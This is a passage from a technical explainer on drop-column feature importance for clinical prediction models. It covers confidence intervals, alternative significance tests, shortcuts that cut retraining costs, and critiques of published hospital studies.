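If removing creatinine makes a model slightly less accurate, the drop could be real, or it could be due to which patients happened to be in the data. Another hospital running the same code might find that accuracy went up. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the score would change if someone repeated the analysis with different patients.

### Where the variation comes from

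The held-out patients are one source of variation, because a few unusual ones can change the sign of a small drop. In the earlier four-patient table, the feature scored 0.04, but without patient 1 it would have scored −0.017.

The measured drop also depends on the training patients, since a different sample would have produced different full and reduced models. For many learners, it also depends on randomness in training. Because the flaws of two separately trained models do not cancel out, a useless feature can score above or below zero even with unlimited test patients.

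Adding test patients reduces only the variation that comes from the test set. A hospital with 1,000 training patients and 100,000 test patients could measure almost exactly how much worse its reduced model predicts than its full model, but it wouldn't know whether training on a different 1,000 patients would have given a similar result.

How much of this variation an interval should include depends on the question. *xplainfi* distinguishes questions about a fitted model, a learner, and the best possible predictor in the population.

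| Question | What the interval must account for |
|---|---|
| How much worse is this reduced model than this full model? | Test patients |
| How much worse does this learner usually do without the feature? | Test patients, training patients, randomness of training |
| How much does the feature add to the best possible predictions? | All of these, and the learner's distance from the best possible predictor |

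### Scoring both models on the same patients

Some patients are much harder to predict than others, whichever model the analyst uses. Suppose each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 across patients, and the reduced model's average error is 0.010 higher than the full model's. If the analyst scores the models on separate sets of 200 patients, the standard error of the drop (its typical distance from the value that unlimited test patients would give) is √(0.25²/200 + 0.25²/200) = 0.025, or two and a half times the drop.

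Scoring both models on the same 200 patients removes most of this noise, because a patient whose outcome is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other. If the patient-by-patient differences have a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the average difference is 0.12/√200 = 0.0085, about a third as large.

### An interval for two fitted models

Lei and colleagues use these paired differences to build a confidence interval:

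1. Randomly split the patients into two halves.
2. Train the full model and the reduced model on one half.
3. For each patient in the other half, subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss.
4. Take the mean of these differences, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval.

In the example, the interval is 0.010 ± 1.96 × 0.0085, or about −0.007 to 0.027. The data are compatible with no drop and with a drop almost three times as large as the estimate. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero only with at least about 554 test patients. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.010 would require about 1,130.

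A few patients with extreme differences can strongly affect the mean, so Lei and colleagues also suggest testing the median difference. The simplest way is the sign test, which counts the patients whose predictions got worse. If predictions got worse for 115 of 200 patients, the p-value would be about 0.02, because a fair coin gives at least 115 heads in 200 tosses about 2% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, but it assumes that they are spread symmetrically around their median.

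The mean difference and the median difference can lead to opposite conclusions. A blood test that greatly improves the predictions for one patient in ten and does nothing for the others has a positive mean and a median of about zero. A hospital would probably want to keep that test, so it should look at the mean.

AUROC has no per-patient loss, so the analyst can't follow these steps directly but can use the bootstrap instead. The analyst draws a new test set from the original with replacement, computes both models' AUROCs on it, subtracts them, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the differences gives the interval. Precision depends mainly on the smaller outcome group, so the roughly 32 deaths in the Kunshan test set limit it more than the 246 survivors do.

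Lei and colleagues also construct an interval for the extra error in each case. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and six features, three of them irrelevant, every interval for the irrelevant features contained zero. Many of the intervals for the relevant features were above zero, in cases where the feature's value affected the outcome.

### What that interval leaves out

The interval treats the two trained models as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the choice of training patients and from randomness in training. It can also be very narrow around a drop that doesn't reflect any relationship between the removed input and the outcome.

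In an *xplainfi* example with 5,000 simulated cases and four features, only the first and third features affected the outcome. The second had a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and the fourth was noise. The analysis trained a random forest with and without each feature and applied the Wilcoxon test, correcting for the four comparisons. Both features that had no effect on the outcome got very small p-values, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the second and about 2 × 10⁻³³ for the fourth.

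As with Mentch and Zhou's noise columns, the reduced forests really did predict worse. The likely reason is that the software, ranger, by default sets the number of candidate columns at each split to the square root of the total, rounded down. With four columns, each split chose between two candidates, but with three it had only one, picked at random. The scores were also tiny, at 0.002 and 0.004, compared with 0.75 for the first feature.

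In the same output, all four intervals lie entirely above the scores printed beside them, probably because the differences in loss are skewed and the Wilcoxon interval and the score summarize them differently. An analyst who reports this interval should therefore say which quantity it describes.

To include the variation in training, the analyst can repeat the whole procedure on many random splits and look at the spread of the scores. The splits share patients, so their results are not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow. *xplainfi* offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which adds the ratio of test patients to training patients to the variance calculation. With 15 splits that each train on two-thirds of the patients, it multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/15 + 1/2 instead of 1/15, which makes the interval about 2.9 times as wide. The corrected intervals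 are better but still not exact, and using the correction for drop-column importance is still experimental.

### An interval for the population

In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Brian Williamson and colleagues show how to build an interval for a feature's conditional importance in the population. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition of importance, with a form of refitting that takes less compute.

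The analyst doesn't know the best possible predictors, so they train a flexible learner and use its models instead. This biases the score by only about the square of the models' error, because the best predictor maximizes performance, and small changes to a predictor near that maximum barely affect performance.

The learner's error must still shrink faster than 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of patients. With 10,000 patients, that threshold is 0.1, and an error of that size could bias the score by about its square, 0.01. Sampling noise is typically about 1/√10,000, which is also 0.01, so a learner with a larger error could bias the score by more than the noise.

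Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which scores patients fold by fold, as in cross-validation. They tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000. Two features determined the outcome, and dropping one or the other reduced the best possible accuracy by 0.136 or 0.236. With cross-fitting, the 95% intervals contained the true drop about 95% of the time once the samples were large. Without it, intervals based on random forests or on a combination of learners contained the true drop too rarely. Small samples with many irrelevant features also gave poor intervals.

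### Why the interval fails when the true importance is zero

If a feature is useless, the best predictor with it and the best predictor without it are the same function. The difference in loss would then be exactly zero for every patient, and so would its standard deviation. Real models only approach zero difference as the training data grow. The estimated drop and its standard error both shrink, and whether the drop looks significant depends on which shrinks faster.

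Suppose the feature is useless, and the unpredictable part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 across 10,000 test patients. The full model's predictions have an average squared distance of 0.010 from the best possible ones, and the reduced model's have 0.012, so the estimated drop is about 0.002. If the two models' predictions typically differ by 0.05, the differences in loss have a standard deviation of about 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the standard error is 0.001. The 95% interval runs from just above zero to 0.004, so the useless feature looks important. If the full model had been worse by the same amount, the estimated drop would have been about −0.002.

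That interval is correct for the two fitted models, because the reduced one does predict slightly worse, but it is wrong for the population, where the importance is zero.

Williamson and colleagues fix this by estimating the two models' performance on separate groups of patients. Each estimate then has its own sampling noise, which remains even when the feature is useless, so the usual normal approximation works again. In their simulations, cross-fitted tests of this kind had the intended false alarm rate.

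But using separate groups also loses the benefit of pairing. In the example with 200 test patients, each model would be scored on a different 100, and the standard error would rise from 0.0085 to 0.035. The interval would run from −0.059 to 0.079. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would take about 3,470 test patients.

Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* that larger samples don't remove this disadvantage. With 100 times as many patients, the smallest importance that the separate-groups test can detect becomes about 10 times smaller, while for a linear model the best available tests can detect an importance about 100 times smaller. The separate-groups test also fails if none of the features predicts the outcome, because both performance estimates then lose their sampling noise.

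Another fix keeps the pairing but widens the interval. In one version, Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the margin by the standard deviation of the outcome divided by the square root of the number of patients. If 16% of the 200 patients died, this adds about 0.026, more than the original margin of 0.017. When Reyero Lobo and colleagues used a similar correction on the breast cancer data, it identified no important features.

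None of these tests works without assumptions. Lundborg and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous data, a test that keeps its false alarm rate for every possible useless feature can't detect any useful feature more often than that rate. Every p-value for a feature therefore depends on the learner predicting well enough.

An analyst can avoid part of the problem by asking whether the drop is large enough to matter, instead of whether it is zero. In Williamson and colleagues' test, the analyst can set a minimum drop, such as 0.005 in AUROC. Setting a minimum matters most for large hospital databases, where a drop too small to affect any patient's care can still be statistically significant. The test still needs separate groups, because the true importance could be zero.

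### How drop-column tests compare with others

The generalized covariance measure is an alternative that does not compare two models' losses. For creatinine, the analyst would:

1. Predict each patient's creatinine from the other features, and keep the error.
2. Predict each patient's outcome from the other features, and keep that error too.
3. Multiply the two errors for each patient, and test whether the products average zero.

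If patients with unexpectedly high creatinine also tend to have unexpectedly bad outcomes, the average is positive, and creatinine adds information.

Zheng and Raskutti, in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compared the covariance measure with drop-column importance by dividing each score's standard deviation by its mean. They proved that the covariance measure has the lower ratio for every feature in a linear model, whatever the correlations. In the kidney example, drop-column importance would need about 3.7 times as many patients to get the same ratio for creatinine, and about 3.2 times as many for heart rate.

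The advantage is at most fourfold, and it is largest for weak features. It arises because the drop-column score depends on the square of the coefficient, and squaring roughly doubles a small percentage error. If the estimated coefficient is 10% too high, the drop is about 21% too high. The comparison shows that small drops are hard to measure precisely, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often each test would detect a feature.

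Zheng and Raskutti also ran simulations with 1,000 cases and 20 features, eight of which affected the outcome. They repeated each simulation 100 times with gradient boosting. The methods performed similarly on a linear outcome. When the features had curved effects, the covariance measure detected more of them but took about twice as long. When the outcome depended on products of features, neither method detected many of the features that mattered.

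Another of their simulations included a feature that had no effect of its own but was correlated with a real one. The covariance measure detected the real feature at every correlation up to 0.9, while drop-column importance was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries.

They also used both methods to choose features for predicting the prices of 1,863 Airbnb listings in Quebec City. With gradient boosting, the features chosen by the covariance measure gave a mean squared error of 0.251, compared with 0.296 for those chosen by drop-column importance. Part of the difference may be because the covariance measure generally keeps more features. On a data set about social media use and productivity, the difference between the two methods' errors was smaller than the variation between folds.

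The covariance measure can miss a feature whose high and low values have the same effect, because the products cancel out. For example, if fever and low body temperature are equally dangerous, the measure could score temperature at zero, while drop-column importance with a flexible learner would detect its effect.

Lundborg and colleagues designed their test to avoid this problem. They use half the data to learn what the feature adds to the predictions, whatever its form, and the other half to check whether this contribution is related to the part of the outcome that the other features can't explain. The test can detect effects in both directions, and in linear models it reaches the faster rate of improvement.

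*Semi-knockoffs* tests a feature without splitting the data into training and test sets. It makes two artificial versions of the feature, one predicted from the other features and one from the other features plus the outcome. If the feature adds nothing to the others, the outcome doesn't help predict the feature, so the model should do equally well with either version. A Wilcoxon test compares the model's losses on the two versions.

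The experiments used 300 cases and 50 features, with 50 repetitions. In a linear simulation, the drop-column test with separate groups made more false discoveries than intended and had low power. The new test detected more features while keeping false discoveries under control. Keeping all the data for training improved the gradient boosting model's R-squared from 0.886 to 0.91. On the breast cancer data, the team added a useless feature that had a correlation of 0.6 with the original ones. The new test found important features and controlled its error rate for the added one.

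*AICO* likewise offers exact p-values and intervals for the features of a trained model. These methods are better than drop-column tests at deciding whether a feature matters, at least in the settings their developers chose. But a hospital also needs to know how much accuracy it would lose without a blood test such as creatinine, and a p-value from *Semi-knockoffs* or the covariance measure doesn't measure that loss. The hospital can use one of these methods to decide whether creatinine adds information, and a paired drop-column interval to estimate how much accuracy it adds.

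### Uncertain ranks and many features

The order of two features can be uncertain even when both scores are clearly positive. To compare creatinine with heart rate, the analyst can take each patient's loss from the model without creatinine and subtract the loss from the model without heart rate. The full model's losses cancel out. If the average difference is 0.004 and its standard deviation is 0.15, the 95% interval for 200 patients is −0.017 to 0.025, so the data don't show which feature should rank higher.

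The highest estimated drop in a ranking is also likely to be too large. Suppose all 41 features were useless and each estimated drop had an independent standard error of 0.0085. The highest of the 41 would still be about 0.018 on average, nearly twice the drop of 0.010 in the earlier example. An ordinary confidence interval for the highest score does not account for this selection.

Repeating the analysis shows which ranks are stable. Zheng and Raskutti kept the features selected in at least four of five folds. The choice of performance measure can affect p-values more than ranks. Williamson and colleagues scored groups of HIV features by how much each group added to geographic information. The same five groups ranked highest under both accuracy and AUROC, although the p-values differed greatly.

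Testing many features also produces false positives. With 41 useless features and a 5% false positive rate, about two will appear important on average, and the chance of at least one is 88% if the tests are independent. Lei and colleagues suggest dividing the false positive rate by the number of features tested. For 41 features, this raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.96 to about 3.23, so the interval for the drop of 0.010 widens to about −0.017 to 0.037.

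One demonstration of the correction used 200 cases with 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a linear method that drops weak features, kept 17 features on the training half, including all five real ones. On the other half, the intervals for the real features were well above zero, while those for the other 12 were close to zero. Because the lasso chose the features using only the training half, the analysis had to correct for 17 tests instead of 500.

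*xplainfi* also offers less strict corrections, which limit the expected share of false positives among the features declared important. These suit exploratory work, such as choosing 10 blood tests for further study, where one false lead is acceptable. The package applies these corrections only to the p-values, so the intervals it prints alongside are uncorrected.

All these corrections reduce the chance of calling a useless feature important, but stricter ones make it easier to miss a useful feature. A hospital that wants to stop ordering a blood test needs to avoid that second mistake, so it should look at the upper end of the interval. In the example, the drop is not statistically significant, but the upper limit of 0.027 means the data are still consistent with a loss nearly three times the estimate.

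## What retraining costs and how to reduce it

Drop-column importance takes one training for the full model and one for each feature, so *p* features need *p* + 1 trainings. With 40 features, that is 41 trainings for one split of the data and 410 for ten random splits. Shuffling a feature's values instead of dropping the feature reuses the full model, so ten splits need only ten trainings.

Tuning multiplies the number again. Suppose the analyst tries 50 combinations of hyperparameters for a model before settling on one:

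| Procedure, with 40 features and ten random splits | Trainings |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each column, no tuning | 10 |
| Drop each column, no tuning | 410 |
| Drop each column, tune only the full model | 900 |
| Drop each column, tune every model | 20,500 |

If one training takes a minute, 410 take about seven hours and 20,500 take two weeks. The trainings don't depend on one another, so an analyst with several computers can run them at the same time, which shortens the wait but not the total computing time.

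Parr and colleagues gave early timings for their New York apartment data, which had 38,640 training rows and four features. Dropping each column took about 20 seconds, and shuffling each column took about 1 second. They called their timings "completely unscientific", but the gap widens with more features, because each new feature requires another round of training for the drop-column method and only another round of predictions for shuffling.

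The number of trainings also limits researchers. In the simulations of *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tuning one boosted-tree model took 50 trainings (ten settings, each tested on five folds). With 50 features, tuning the full model once and reusing its settings for every reduced model takes 101 trainings per simulated data set, compared with 2,601 if every reduced model is tuned too.

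### Training fewer or smaller models

The simplest way to reduce computation is to train every model on a random subset of the patients. Parr and colleagues suggest this, though they add that the method still takes an extreme amount of computation. With a subset, the scores reflect how the learner performs on less data. With 7,000 patients, the learner may miss a weak effect that it would find with 70,000, so a feature that matters a little can score zero.

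Cutting the held-out data saves much less time, because making predictions is usually far quicker than training. Parr and colleagues found that 3,500 held-out rows were enough for stable shuffling scores on two data sets, but measuring small drops takes more. If the differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier example, 3,500 patients give a standard error of 0.002, so a real drop of that size could be mistaken for noise.

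Another option is to screen the features with a quick score and retrain only for those that pass. Shuffling works for this because in a linear model a feature's permutation importance is always at least twice its drop-column importance. Dropping a feature that scores near zero when shuffled therefore does the model little harm. If 12 of the 40 features pass the screen, ten splits need 130 trainings instead of 410. The reduced models should still include the 28 features that failed, since removing them would change what the score measures. The analyst should also screen on the training data alone, or features that passed by luck will score too high on the held-out data.

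Grouping saves trainings too. Forty columns in ten groups need 11 trainings per split.

### Correcting the full model instead of retraining it

Retraining from scratch discards everything the full model learned, although most of it would still be useful. In the kidney example, dropping creatinine changes only the coefficient of urea, from 0.5 to 0.95.

Several shortcuts begin with the full model, set creatinine to its average for every patient, and then adjust the model to make up for the loss. A column with the same value in every row contains no information, so this is equivalent to deleting it. If the adjustment stops partway, the score lands somewhere between the score from blanking and the score from retraining:

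| Coefficient of urea | Creatinine's score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (blanking, no adjustment) | 0.25 |
| 0.725 | 0.098 |
| 0.909 | 0.049 |
| 0.95 (full retraining) | 0.0475 |

A shortcut that only partly adjusts the model to a feature's removal makes the feature look more important than it is. With small samples, it can occasionally understate importance instead, but a shortcut score near zero is generally safer to trust than a high one. An analyst can therefore run a shortcut on every feature and fully retrain the model only for the few whose scores will affect a decision.

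### LazyVI

A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights, and ordinary training adjusts them in many small steps. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, replace those steps with a single calculation. Their method, LazyVI (VI stands for variable importance), works as follows:

1. Train the full network once.
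2. Replace the feature with its average in the training data, and record the full network's error on each case.
3. For each case, calculate how much the prediction would change if each weight moved slightly.
4. Treat the network as if its predictions changed in a straight line with the weights, and find the changes in the weights that best remove the errors. A penalty discourages large changes.
5. Add these changes to the weights, and score the adjusted network on held-out data with the feature still set to its average.

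Step 4 is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It has an exact solution, so it doesn't need a long training run. In the kidney example, a penalty of 0.1 would raise urea's coefficient to 0.909, while a penalty of 1 would raise it only to 0.725.

Gao and colleagues tested LazyVI on 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases with four features, two of which determined a yes-or-no outcome. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the search for a good penalty, while retraining took 7.5 seconds. Both methods had little bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true drop about 95% of the time.

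They also predicted winter rainfall in the American Southwest from ten measures of ocean temperature, several of which were nearly identical. Blanking greatly exaggerated the importance of two measures of El Niño, while LazyVI's estimates stayed close to those from retraining. In a larger version with 220 ocean locations, they removed between 10% and 99% of the locations at a time. LazyVI took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2, a much smaller saving than in the first test.

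The straight-line approximation is accurate only near the full model's weights. When Gao and colleagues made the approximation around random weights, the scores were much less accurate and varied more. Accuracy could also suffer if a feature is so important that removing it requires large changes to the weights. The calculation would then correct only part of the loss, and the score would be too high. Wider networks follow the approximation better and gave more reliable intervals, but they also take longer to compute.

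### Lazy training for yes-or-no outcomes

Most hospital models predict a yes-or-no outcome such as death. LazyVI's ridge regression minimizes squared error, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* replaces the ridge regression with a penalized logistic regression. Logistic regression has no one-step solution, so the computer repeats a short calculation until the answer stops changing. The paper also proves a tighter bound on the approximation error. Under the 2022 proof, that error could be as large as the sampling noise, which is too large to justify an ordinary confidence interval.

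In simulations with 5,000 cases and ten features, nine of which affected the outcome, lazy training detected each of the nine in at least 96% of the runs and wrongly flagged the tenth in about 5%. For the linear outcome, lazy training took about 6 hours, while dnn-inference, a package that tests features in neural networks, took about 23. For the curved outcome, the times were about 9 and 46 hours.

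A second experiment compared lazy training directly with retraining. The network had to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, and the team removed blocks of pixels instead of single features, because neighboring pixels are highly correlated. These are the scores for two of the blocks, measured as a rise in cross-entropy:

| Block removed | Retraining | Lazy training | Blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half of the image | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.050 |
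| Small square where the 8's lower loop closes | 0.029 | 0.031 | about 0.12 |

Lazy training was almost exact for the small square but 72% too high for the bottom half. An incomplete adjustment should produce this error, because a network that loses half the image has to change much more. The scores for the top half are weaker evidence because the paper reports two values for lazy training, 0.0338 and 0.0046, and only the first is statistically significant.

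Whether lazy training saves time depends on whether the analyst counts the time spent choosing the penalty. The final lazy calculation took 4 to 5 seconds per block, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. But the team first chose the penalty by testing ten values on three folds, which required 30 more calculations per block. If each took even half as long as the final one, lazy training would have taken about 70 seconds per block, longer than retraining. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the penalty takes most of the time, and they expect better starting points and a different optimizer to reduce it.

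### Warm start and early stopping

Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, avoid the penalty. They set the feature to its average, continue training from the full model's weights (the warm start), and stop after a short time. Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty because it keeps the weights close to their starting values. In the kidney example, if each training step closed 10% of the remaining gap, urea's coefficient would be about 0.73 after seven steps and 0.91 after 23.

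The best time to stop depends on the true reduced model, which the analyst doesn't know. Sun and Raskutti therefore set aside some of the training cases and stop when the error on them has not improved for several rounds. With 5,000 cases, they trained the full model on 3,750. They used about 2,810 of those to continue training and the other 940 to decide when to stop, and calculated the score on the 1,250 cases not used for either. The full model had already trained on the 940 stopping cases, so those cases are not completely independent evidence of when to stop.

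The method also works for gradient boosting, the type of learner used for the intensive-care model. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To drop creatinine, the analyst would keep the existing trees, set creatinine to its average, and add new trees that correct the resulting errors. The old trees still split on creatinine, but each of those splits now sends every patient the same way. A true refit would have used those splits for other features, so the new trees have to make up the difference, and creatinine's score will be too high if the analyst adds too few. Sun and Raskutti's proofs for boosting cover a simplified version with symmetric trees and added randomness, so they do not directly cover a standard XGBoost model.

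In a simulation with six features, two of them correlated, the warm-start scores stayed accurate as the correlation rose, while blanking increasingly overstated the features' importance. In another simulation, with 100 features and 5,000 cases, the warm start was faster than retraining and more accurate than blanking. LazyVI was about as accurate as the warm start but took much longer, because its search for a penalty slows down as the number of cases grows. The 0.6 seconds that Gao and colleagues reported came from data sets with only 1,000 cases.

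Sun and Raskutti's method clearly speeds up the estimation of Shapley values, where the time saved adds up over many subsets. With ten features and 50 sampled subsets per estimate, it took a half to a third as long as retraining. They applied it to nitrogen oxide emissions from a gas turbine in Turkey, using 7,384 hourly records from nine sensors. The drop-column scores were all low because the sensors were highly correlated, so they switched to Shapley values, and the turbine inlet temperature had the highest.

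A warm start can also make the score too low, or even negative, because the reduced model gets extra training that the full model never had. If the full model stopped training too soon, the extra rounds could improve the reduced model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. Training the full model for the same number of extra rounds would show whether this is happening.

### Reusing small models that never had the feature

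Minipatch ensembles avoid retraining by a different route. Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, train a large number of small models, each on a random handful of patients and features, which they call a minipatch. The average of the small models is the full model's prediction. To score creatinine, the analyst would:

1. Predict each patient's outcome by averaging the small models that did not train on that patient.
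2. Predict it again by averaging only the small models that trained on neither that patient nor creatinine.
3. Subtract the first prediction's error from the second's, and average the differences over all the patients.

The analyst trains no new models after the initial training. Every patient also serves as a held-out case, so the analyst doesn't have to set any aside. Gan and colleagues suggest training each small model on about the square root of the number of patients and of the number of features. For the 73,210 intensive-care patients and 41 features, that is about 270 patients and six features per model. Of 10,000 small models, about 8,500 would leave out creatinine. All 10,000 would together process 2.7 million patient rows, about as many as 37 trainings on the full table, but with six columns per row instead of 41. The total would be the same whether the analyst wanted scores for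 one feature or all 41.

With enough small models, the average in step 2 is exactly what the ensemble would have predicted if the analyst had trained it without creatinine. The score is therefore a true drop-column score for the ensemble, but it can differ greatly from the score for XGBoost or any other model trained on the whole table.

Gan and colleagues work out the difference for linear models with independent features. Suppose a table has 40 features, and each small model gets six of them. Ten features have a coefficient of 1 and the others have no effect. Each feature appears in only 15% of the small models, so the ensemble effectively multiplies its coefficient by 0.15. By the paper's formula, a real feature scores 0.22 and a useless one scores −0.07. Dropping the same columns from an ordinary linear regression with plenty of data would give 1 and 0. Useless features score below zero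 because the small models without them include the real features more often. A feature with a small real effect can score below zero for the same reason.

Correlated features change the ranking as well. These are the scores in the kidney example if the analyst trains small models on every possible set of one or two features, with unlimited data:

| Features in each small model | Creatinine | Heart rate |
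|---|---|---|
| One | 0.114 | −0.036 |
| Two | 0.029 | 0.141 |
| All three (ordinary drop-column importance) | 0.0475 | 0.16 |

When each small model has only one feature, creatinine and urea never appear in the same model, so neither can replace the other. The kidney markers then rank above heart rate. Someone asking whether kidney function matters might prefer that ranking, but it doesn't measure what a hospital's own model would lose without the creatinine test. An analyst should therefore report the minipatch size along with the scores.

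More recent methods are designed to improve the ensemble's predictions, which suffer when most of the small models lack the important features. *LOCO-AdaMP* uses the drop-column scores to decide which features to sample more often as training continues. Yinan Cheng and Lili Zheng report substantially better predictions with this method and prove that the confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even though the scores influence the sampling. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling to select features. These methods suit an analyst who is willing to use the ensemble for predictions.

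### Models that take the training table as input

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN need no retraining. Their developers train them in advance on a very large number of other tables. The analyst gives the model the hospital's past patients with their outcomes, together with the new patients, and it predicts the new outcomes in one pass through the network, without changing the network's weights.

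Dropping creatinine therefore takes one more forward pass per split, on tables without that column. With 40 features and ten splits, the analyst needs 410 forward passes and no training or tuning. Each pass is a full refit, not an approximation, because the only way to refit these models is to supply a different table.

Each pass can still take a lot of computation, because the network has to process the whole training table. To limit computation in its simulations, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, published in November 2026, cut the number of networks that TabPFN-3 averages from eight to four and scored only 30 of the features in tables with 200 cases and 50 features.

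A simulation study compared the foundation models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 with three kinds of boosted trees and a linear method. It covered 48 combinations of sample size, number of features, correlation and type of outcome, with 50 data sets for each. Some features affected the outcome, some were only correlated with those that did, and 60% were noise. Because the researchers wrote the formulas that generated the data, they could calculate each feature's true conditional importance and compare it with the estimated drop-column scores.

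For every type of outcome, both foundation models recovered the relative sizes of the scores better than any of the boosted trees. When the outcome depended on products of features, their typical error was 0.027 and 0.028, compared with 0.044 to 0.058 for boosted trees. They also ranked the features slightly better. For outcomes with curved effects, their rank correlation with the truth was 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for boosted trees.

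TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 were not clearly better at finding which features mattered at all. In one setting, with 1,000 cases, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended on products of features, an average of 75% of the boosted trees' top-ranked features were truly important, compared with 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2. The linear method did well when effects were linear or began only above a threshold, and much worse when they were curved or the outcome depended on products.

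Part of the foundation models' advantage may exist because the researchers reused the full model's settings, including the number of trees, for every reduced boosted-tree model. The simulated features all followed bell curves and had no missing values, and the outcomes were all numerical. Hospital tables have skewed values, many gaps, and often yes-or-no outcomes. An analyst who uses a foundation model on one should therefore check a few of its drop-column scores against those of a tuned conventional model.

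## Ranking laboratory tests and vital signs

Most clinical tables are small enough that researchers can skip these shortcuts and retrain the model without each feature in turn. Few call the result drop-column importance. They usually report an ablation study, a leave-one-variable-out analysis or a sensitivity analysis, so readers have to check whether they retrained the model.

### Removing one measurement at a time

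Miller, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach to identifying important features for achieving step thresholds*, use the name drop-column importance and state that they refitted the models. They studied 268 people who had survived a stroke at least six months earlier and wore a step counter. The models predicted whether a person walked fewer than 2,500 steps a day and whether they walked fewer than 5,500. The first threshold roughly separates people who walk mainly at home from those who get around their community, and the second is a target for physical activity. The 25 features were walking tests, questionnaires and personal details, with no laboratory tests or vital signs.

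The team first used the lasso to cut the 25 features to 7 for the lower threshold and 16 for the higher one. They then scored the remaining features with logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups:

1. Split the patients at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, 100 times, with the same splits for all three learners.
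2. In each split, compute every feature's drop-column importance.
3. Draw 1,000 bootstrap samples from the feature's 100 scores to get a 95% interval for the average.
4. Call the feature important to a learner if the whole interval is above zero.

For the 2,500-step threshold, all seven features were important in logistic regression and the support vector machine. Only the distance a person could walk in six minutes was also important in the random forest. For the 5,500-step threshold, the only feature important in all three models was speed modulation, the difference between a person's fastest and usual walking speeds.

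Requiring three learners to agree guards against the quirks of any one of them, but it also means that the weakest learner alone can cause a feature to be rejected. At the lower threshold, the random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right in each group) of 68%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 50% for guessing. The other six features may have failed the test because the forest used them badly.

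The sizes of the drops are also odd. Removing any one of the seven features lowered the balanced accuracy of logistic regression by at least 6 points. The drops therefore sum to at least 42 points, but the whole model was only about 29 points better than guessing. That can happen when features are useful mainly in combination, but it seems unlikely for years of education and a depression questionnaire. Another possibility is that the team gave extra weight to the smaller group when fitting the full models but not when refitting the reduced ones. This weighting improved logistic regression and the support vector machine by 7.3% to 13.5% and did nothing for the forest. Leaving it out would make every feature appear to matter to the first two learners and few appear to matter to the forest, which is the pattern the team found. This is a conjecture, but checking the team's published code could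 settle it.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the 100 splits reuse the same 268 people. The Nadeau and Bengio correction for overlapping splits would make them about 6.6 times as wide. At the higher threshold, the features together added little accuracy. The models were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 69% for predicting that everyone was inactive.

Miller and colleagues conclude that physical capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching these thresholds. The scores support only the narrower claim that the walking tests improved the predictions of all three learners.

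In *Risk factors and a predictive model for delayed extubation in children*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed single features from a model for 189 children at a hospital in Zhengzhou, China, who had surgery for tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of four heart defects. The model was a logistic regression that used six features to predict whether a child would stay on a ventilator for 48 hours or more, as 101 of them did. Its AUROC was 0.916. Each of its odds ratios is the factor by which the odds of a long stay on the ventilator change when a feature rises by one unit.

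| Feature | Odds ratio | AUROC of the feature alone | Fall in AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inotropic score (dose of heart-stimulating drugs) | 2.00 | 0.866 | 0.092 |
| Oxygenation index | 0.99 | 0.687 | 0.017 |
| McGoon ratio (size of the lung arteries) | 0.11 | 0.627 | 0.010 |
| Width of the heart's outflow to the lungs | 0.71 | 0.692 | 0.007 |
| Time on the heart-lung machine | 1.03 | 0.674 | 0.006 |
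| Speed of blood flow to the lungs after surgery | 1.95 | 0.617 | 0.004 |

The inotropic score and the blood speed have almost the same odds ratio, but removing the inotropic score lowers the AUROC 23 times as much. This is mostly because each odds ratio describes a change of one unit. The blood speed rarely differs between children by more than one meter per second, whereas inotropic scores commonly differ by several points. Wang and colleagues call the McGoon ratio the second strongest predictor because of its odds ratio, but the McGoon ratio usually differs between two children by far less than one unit. The drop in AUROC doesn't depend on units, so it is a better basis for a ranking.

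Wang and colleagues write only that they removed each predictor and recorded the change, so they may not have refitted the model. This probably makes little difference, because the other features could predict at most about 18% of the variation in any one feature, leaving a refitted model little to compensate with. A more serious limitation is that the team seems to have measured the drops on the same children whose data trained the model. They estimated that this inflated the AUROC by 0.007, which is at least as large as each of the three smallest drops. Only the inotropic score's lead is clear, and that is partly because the hospital requires minimal inotropic support before doctors take a child off the ventilator.

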